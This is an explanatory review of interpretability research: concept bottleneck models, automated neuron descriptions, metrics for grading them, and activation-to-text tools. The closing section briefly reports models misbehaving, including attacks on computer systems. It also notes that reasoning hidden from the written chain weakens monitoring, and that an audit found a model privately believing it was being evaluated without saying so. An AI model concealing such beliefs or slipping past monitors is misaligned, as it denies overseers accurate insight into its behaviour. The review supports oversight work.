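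But five weights per class is a much stricter limit than the original 25 to 35. Srivastava and colleagues also report averages over six limits from 5 to 30. Without the result for five, the random layer averages about 66% on ImageNet and the label-free model about 69%. Meaningful concepts therefore probably add only a few percentage points at the sparsity Oikarinen and colleagues used. Tapli and colleagues' objection mostly holds, although their own experiment doesn't establish it for this method.

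### Attempts at a repair

These results are examples of concept leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the concepts mean. Tapli and colleagues try to reduce it by making the concept layer nonlinear, so that the two layers no longer collapse into one. On ImageNet100, using random strings as concepts then lowered the model's accuracy by about 25 points. But its accuracy with sensible concepts was about 85%, so it must still have been around 60% with random strings, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes.

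VLG-CBM, which is from Weng's group but not co-written by Oikarinen, replaces CLIP's scores with labels from Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around objects matching a text description. A language model proposes concepts for each class. Grounding DINO searches that class's images for them, and the concept layer learns to predict which ones it found. VLG-CBM discards concepts that Grounding DINO never finds, such as "loud music".

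Srivastava and colleagues also checked whether a short explanation accounts for a model's decision. On CUB, they kept only the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of the label-free model's predictions but 0.12% of VLG-CBM's, which they had already trained with five weights per class.

VLG-CBM also leaks class information. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out that it looks for a concept only in images of the classes linked to that concept. If only woodpecker photographs can carry the label "a red head", a neuron that learns the label has more or less learned "woodpecker". When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, VLG-CBM still came close to the standard network's accuracy on CUB while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

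Grounding DINO then searched every image for every concept. With about five concepts accounting for 95% of each class score, accuracy on CUB was 69.12%, compared with 76.67% for the standard network and 58.08% for the label-free model. Real concepts beat random words only slightly, so much of VLG-CBM's lead in the table above probably comes from class labels rather than better concepts.

De Santis and colleagues derive their concepts from what the network has already learned. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the backbone's activations as many rarely active features, and GPT-4.1 names each feature and marks whether the named concept is present in about 1,000 images. This method reaches 72.18% accuracy on ImageNet, ten points above the label-free model at the same level of conciseness. The marking costs $0.14 per concept, or about $370 for all 2,648. Random words still do far better than chance,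 which shows that leakage remains, as they acknowledge.

None of these experiments directly measures whether a neuron labelled "striped" detects stripes. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, using artificial images of single objects with known shape, colour and texture. The label-free model with CLIP named the object correctly 99% of the time, but its concept predictions were right only 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

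They then replaced the final layer with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. Accuracy fell to 54% for the label-free model and to 4% for VLG-CBM, compared with about 3% for random guessing among the 36 classes. The learned final layers had evidently been using something other than this rule to predict the class.

The test is harsh because it used geometric shapes on white backgrounds, while CLIP and Grounding DINO learned mostly from natural images. They may fail much less often on photographs. Another result applies more widely. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained the label-free model on true concept labels with 25% flipped at random, it still predicted 98% of concepts correctly. The random mistakes cancelled out during training, whereas CLIP's mistakes persisted because they were consistent.

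Researchers still build on the 2023 method. In *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) take their concepts from GPT-4, keep most of the filters and the cos cubed measure, and add a second set of concepts for broad classes such as "dog".

### Language models and image generators

Oikarinen has co-written two extensions beyond image classification. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) apply the method to text. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, and a sentence-similarity model replaces CLIP. They again train the concept layer with cos cubed, but set negative activations to zero because it's unclear whether a negative score for a concept means its absence or its opposite.

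On Yelp reviews, the resulting classifier scored 98.06%, slightly above the 97.78% of an ordinary fine-tuned model. Part of its accuracy came from a correction step that sets a concept's score to zero on every text outside the class for which ChatGPT proposed the concept. The step raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points across four datasets. It also adds class-label information to the concept scores, much as VLG-CBM does, so the same kind of leakage seems likely.

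Some evidence suggests that the neurons represent the concepts they are named after. When Sun and colleagues switched off the concept "overpriced", the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive for 2,726 reviews. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about overpricing.

Generating text is harder, because no list of concepts contains everything needed to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a second layer, without named concepts, alongside the concept layer. To keep the second layer from encoding the concepts too, they trained it so that a classifier could not recover the concepts from its outputs. Increasing a concept neuron's activation then produced text of the intended kind 76% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 21% to 69% without this training.

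They also built a chatbot with separate neurons for detecting harmful requests and for steering its replies. It detected toxic requests with 99.96% accuracy and followed the steering 91% of the time. This gives useful control over a few chosen properties, but it falls well short of explaining the text, because most of what determines the next word still passes through the unnamed layer.

*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which Oikarinen also co-wrote, does something similar for image generators. It inserts a small network into the middle of a trained generator. One half of the network translates the generator's internal numbers into concepts such as "smiling", plus 40 unnamed numbers for everything else, and the other half translates them back. CLIP can supply the concept labels, and the network trains on images the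 generator produces, so the method needs no real photographs.

On pictures of faces, changing a concept had the intended effect 47% of the time, compared with 26% for an earlier method that trains the whole generator from scratch. Training took 14 hours instead of 50 for one type of generator. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried a simpler version that only predicts the concepts and adjusts the generator's internal numbers until the prediction changes. It succeeded 51% of the time and trained in six hours, but it gives up the bottleneck because the picture no longer passes through the concepts.

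## OpenAI's neuron explanations and mechanistic interpretability

Few language models have a concept bottleneck, so researchers usually have to describe the neurons after training, as CLIP-Dissect does for image networks. OpenAI made the best-known attempt in May 2023, a year after CLIP-Dissect. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much weaker model.

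### GPT-4 as describer and grader

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron outputs one activation per token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI's researchers ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 a list of the five excerpts with the highest activations, showing the activation next to every token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the neuron.

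GPT-4 also helped grade the description. It received the description and some new text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. For the description "days of the week", it should predict a high activation on "Tuesday" and low ones on the words around it. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

OpenAI reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. The method also worked poorly on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and when GPT-4 came up with counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

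OpenAI acknowledged several limits. It found most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting". A short text may not capture a neuron that has many roles or one that responds to something people have no word for. Even a high-scoring description only records a correlation, so it could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

OpenAI's method and CLIP-Dissect both use a more capable model to describe a network's neurons. The main difference is that CLIP-Dissect picks each description from a list, while OpenAI's method lets GPT-4 write any description, such as "the word 'most' and words related to comparison".

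The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. CLIP-Dissect reuses one table of scores, so describing an extra neuron takes almost no additional computation. OpenAI's method needs a new GPT-4 prompt for each neuron. At the average of 2,338 tokens per prompt that Lee and colleagues measured, describing all 307,200 neurons takes about 720 million tokens, not counting grading.

This gap has since narrowed a lot. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods. It estimated a cost of $1,300 with its own pipeline and the open model Llama 3.1, or less than a tenth of a cent per feature.

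### A shorter prompt

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's prompt was part of the problem. It puts a number after every token, which makes the text about four times as long and hard for a person to follow. They tried four replacements. The simplest, called Summary, shows the plain excerpt followed by a list of the tokens with the highest activations. Highlight puts square brackets around those tokens instead. A third prompt does both, and a fourth adds the activation values for the listed tokens only.

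All four prompts were much shorter than the original. Summary used 959 tokens per neuron, and the longest used 1,360. When GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, all four also led to better ones than the original did. Summary raised the average correlation score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. Five of the researchers also rated descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them, and the average rating rose from 3.49 to 4.31.

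With GPT-4 as the describer, the gains disappeared. Ratings were 4.37 for the original prompt and 4.40 for Summary, and none of the differences between prompts was statistically significant. So for a strong model, Summary uses less than half as many tokens with about the same quality. It had a larger effect on the weaker GPT-3.5, which scored about as well on random neurons with Summary as GPT-4 did with OpenAI's prompt.

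Lee and colleagues also measured how closely each description resembled the one OpenAI had published for the same neuron. The new prompts also scored higher on this measure, but it rewards agreement with GPT-4, which can be wrong.

People rated GPT-4's descriptions well over 4 out of 5 for neurons that all had OpenAI scores above 0.35, but the average correlation score for neurons chosen by the same rule was only about 0.23. Some of the gap probably comes from the simulator, which was a version of GPT-3.5 and so weaker than OpenAI's. A description can also look excellent to a reader yet predict the neuron badly, and much of Oikarinen's later work is about how that happens.

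### Descriptions that are too broad

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues treat every way of grading descriptions as a comparison of the two lists used in the correlation score, the neuron's activations and the presence of the concept. Only the metric for comparing them has to change from one method to another. They fitted 19 earlier evaluations into this framework and tested 18 metrics.

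Their motivating example is a neuron that activates only on pets. The probing images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the neuron activates on the first three. Recall is the share of activating images that contain the concept. Precision is the share of images containing the concept that activate the neuron. They also use Network Dissection's measure, intersection over union (IoU), but count images instead of pixels.

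| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same score as "pet", because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal. Precision has the opposite fault and gives "dog" the same score as "pet". Only IoU scores "pet", the correct explanation, above both alternatives.

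Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. Both start from a correct description and damage its list of labels. The missing-labels test deletes half of the positive labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, as if it were too broad. A sound metric should give the damaged list a lower score. To pass, the score only has to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons, both real and idealised.

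Five metrics passed:

- correlation
- cosine similarity
- IoU
- the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall

Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron activates on 100 of 100,000 images, and a description labels exactly those 100. Deleting half of those labels lowers accuracy, the share of images where label and neuron agree, only from 100% to 99.95%.

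Correlation passes easily when it is calculated over a fair sample of inputs, detecting the extra labels for 99.9% of real neurons. To save money, OpenAI instead graded each description on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. With this sampling, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60.3% of neurons.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues had already explained why in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). A neuron might activate only on "2000" while GPT-4 describes it as activating on "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random ones will include it about 0.5% of the time, so the description will almost always get a perfect score. If the two years are equally common, a representative sample would give a correlation of about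 0.71.

OpenAI's team knew of a problem like this. The paper's contributions section credits Leo Gao with first noticing that explanations were overly broad. OpenAI also worded its claim carefully, saying that explanations scoring 0.8 account for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour "according to GPT-4".

The critique also covers Oikarinen's own earlier work. Showing people a neuron's top images and asking whether the description fits measures recall, or something close to it. Oikarinen and colleagues put the human studies of CLIP-Dissect, the label-free concept bottleneck model and Describe-and-Dissect in this group. The 65.5% of descriptions reported as good matches for CLIP-Dissect could therefore include an unknown number that are too broad, such as "animal" for a "pet" neuron. WPMI, the measure CLIP-Dissect uses to choose its words, was borderline, passing with some settings and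 failing with others. In 2025 the researchers knew of no human study that used a passing metric, but their comparison with paid raters has since used one.

Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both tests doesn't make a metric good. Cosine similarity passes, but its value changes when a constant is added to all of a neuron's activations. So they also checked how consistently each metric ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, mostly on output neurons, whose correct descriptions are known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored highest at 0.88. Recall scored 0.67, and correlation with top-and-random sampling scored 0.66. Hidden neurons may behave differently, but this ranking of the metrics fits the results of the two tests.

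### An independent check of OpenAI's best descriptions

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, also measured how wrong OpenAI's descriptions were. They randomly selected 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all neurons.

For each description, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit it, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron activated. The neuron activated 64% of the time. They then searched a large body of text for tokens that did activate the neuron, and used GPT-3.5 to check whether the description covered them. It covered half. Together these results give an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. Among these 300, a higher score from OpenAI didn't go with a higher F1 score (the correlation was −0.1).

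Some explanations did not match when the neuron activated. A neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Another, described as "years, specifically four-digit years", activated on 1959 but not on 2003.

The check is strict in that it counts any activation above zero, so a neuron that responds weakly to many things is marked down for each of them. Even so, these were OpenAI's best descriptions, and it's hard to rely on one that is wrong about a third of the things it names.

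Part of the trouble is that English descriptions can be vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether pasta or mozzarella counts. Huang and colleagues doubt that ordinary language is precise enough to describe neurons and suggest using a formal language, such as a programming language, instead. CLIP-Dissect's single-word descriptions avoid some of this vagueness but convey less information.

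### What a neuron causes

All of these tests check whether a description matches a neuron's activations, but mechanistic interpretability has a larger goal. Nelson Elhage and colleagues compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, in a passage that testingthewaters (2026) quotes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. A neuron description is closer to a note on when one variable in that program is large, and it leaves out what the program then does with the variable.

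OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on periods. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The description "periods" is true in both cases, but an engineer who wanted to change the model's behaviour would need to know which function the neuron served.

Huang and colleagues tested this gap directly. They gave GPT-2 XL simple tasks, such as converting units, changing a verb's tense or naming a capital city. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced the activations of chosen neurons with those from another prompt. For example, if the chosen neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving them their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001.

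When Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's descriptions to choose the neurons, the swap worked about as often as with randomly chosen neurons on most tasks. Descriptions about numbers did somewhat better. For most tasks, then, the descriptions would have been little help in deciding which parts of the model to edit.

Huang and colleagues got far better results with a third method, which chose neurons whose activations were high on the relevant tokens and low on others. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. This gives Oikarinen's approach some support, because it suggests that knowing accurately what activates a neuron helps to find the neurons that matter. OpenAI's descriptions may have failed here because they were inaccurate rather than because they described inputs. But 20% of a layer is still more than a thousand neurons, and Huang and colleagues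 found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected.

Oikarinen and colleagues accept that describing what activates a unit is only one building block of mechanistic interpretability. They distinguish these input-based descriptions from output-based ones, which describe how the network's output changes when the unit's activation changes. They consider the two kinds equally important and think an ideal explanation would include both, perhaps as separate texts. Their framework handles only input-based descriptions, and they say this is perhaps its most significant limitation.

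Even both descriptions together wouldn't show how neurons combine into circuits, the groups of connected units that carry out a computation. OpenAI named discovering circuits automatically as a long-term aim, but neither its method nor CLIP-Dissect does this.

### Features or neurons

Many researchers responded to polysemantic neurons by describing the rarely active features of sparse autoencoders instead, hoping that each feature has a single meaning. They still have to work out what each feature means, so the methods for describing neurons carry over almost unchanged. The framework of Oikarinen and colleagues treats features as units, just as it does neurons.

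The grading problem also carries over, and probably gets worse, because the failing metrics do worst on units that rarely activate. Oikarinen and colleagues note that Anthropic's autoencoder studies of 2023 and 2024 graded descriptions using rank correlation with top-and-random sampling. In their tests, this combination detected missing labels for 80% of neurons and extra labels for 60%, so it fails both tests.

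Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's project, now thinks the move away from neurons was a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for polysemantic neurons. The 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by the most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a far newer language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main function, often with small related ones. In Cammarata's view, most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things began with one idea and expanded from it, like a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

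If this is right, it removes a large objection to describing networks neuron by neuron. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, though, and the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts. In smaller samples, the figure is closer to 97% if one counts only strong activations. Oikarinen and colleagues warn about this choice because a neuron can look easy to interpret at its highest activations and less so at lower ones.

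Some evidence suggests that the weak activations don't matter much. According to testingthewaters, Goodfire reports in a companion post that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a language model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. This can be consistent with Oikarinen and Weng's finding that a ResNet-50 neuron's top 15 images account for about 0.26% of its effect, because 15 images out of 50,000 is 0.03%, far less than the 8% of activations that Goodfire kept. If both results are true, a description has to cover many more activations than the handful that GPT-4 or a human rater usually sees.

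### Putting whole states into words

Large laboratories have become less interested in explaining every component. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could make measurable progress on. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to work that could help safety within about 18 months.

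One reason is that models have started to misbehave in ways that need investigating now, including attacks on real computer systems. Another is that reading a model's written reasoning may be getting less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes tools that look at internal activations more urgent. Explaining the mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

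*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses two copies of a language model. The first, the verbalizer, turns a list of activations into a text. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activations from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activations are close to the originals. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the texts revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

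CLIP-Dissect and OpenAI's method describe what one unit does across many inputs, while the natural language autoencoder describes what many units are doing together at one moment. An auditor who wants to know why a model took a particular action probably needs the second kind of description, and can get it without having a description of each neuron.

Recovering activations from a text is much like OpenAI's simulation step. Oikarinen and Weng's warning about shared codes is more serious here, because the two copies learn together. The training doesn't explicitly reward texts for being readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nonetheless found that the texts became more informative as training went on, and they used other methods to confirm the audit's findings.
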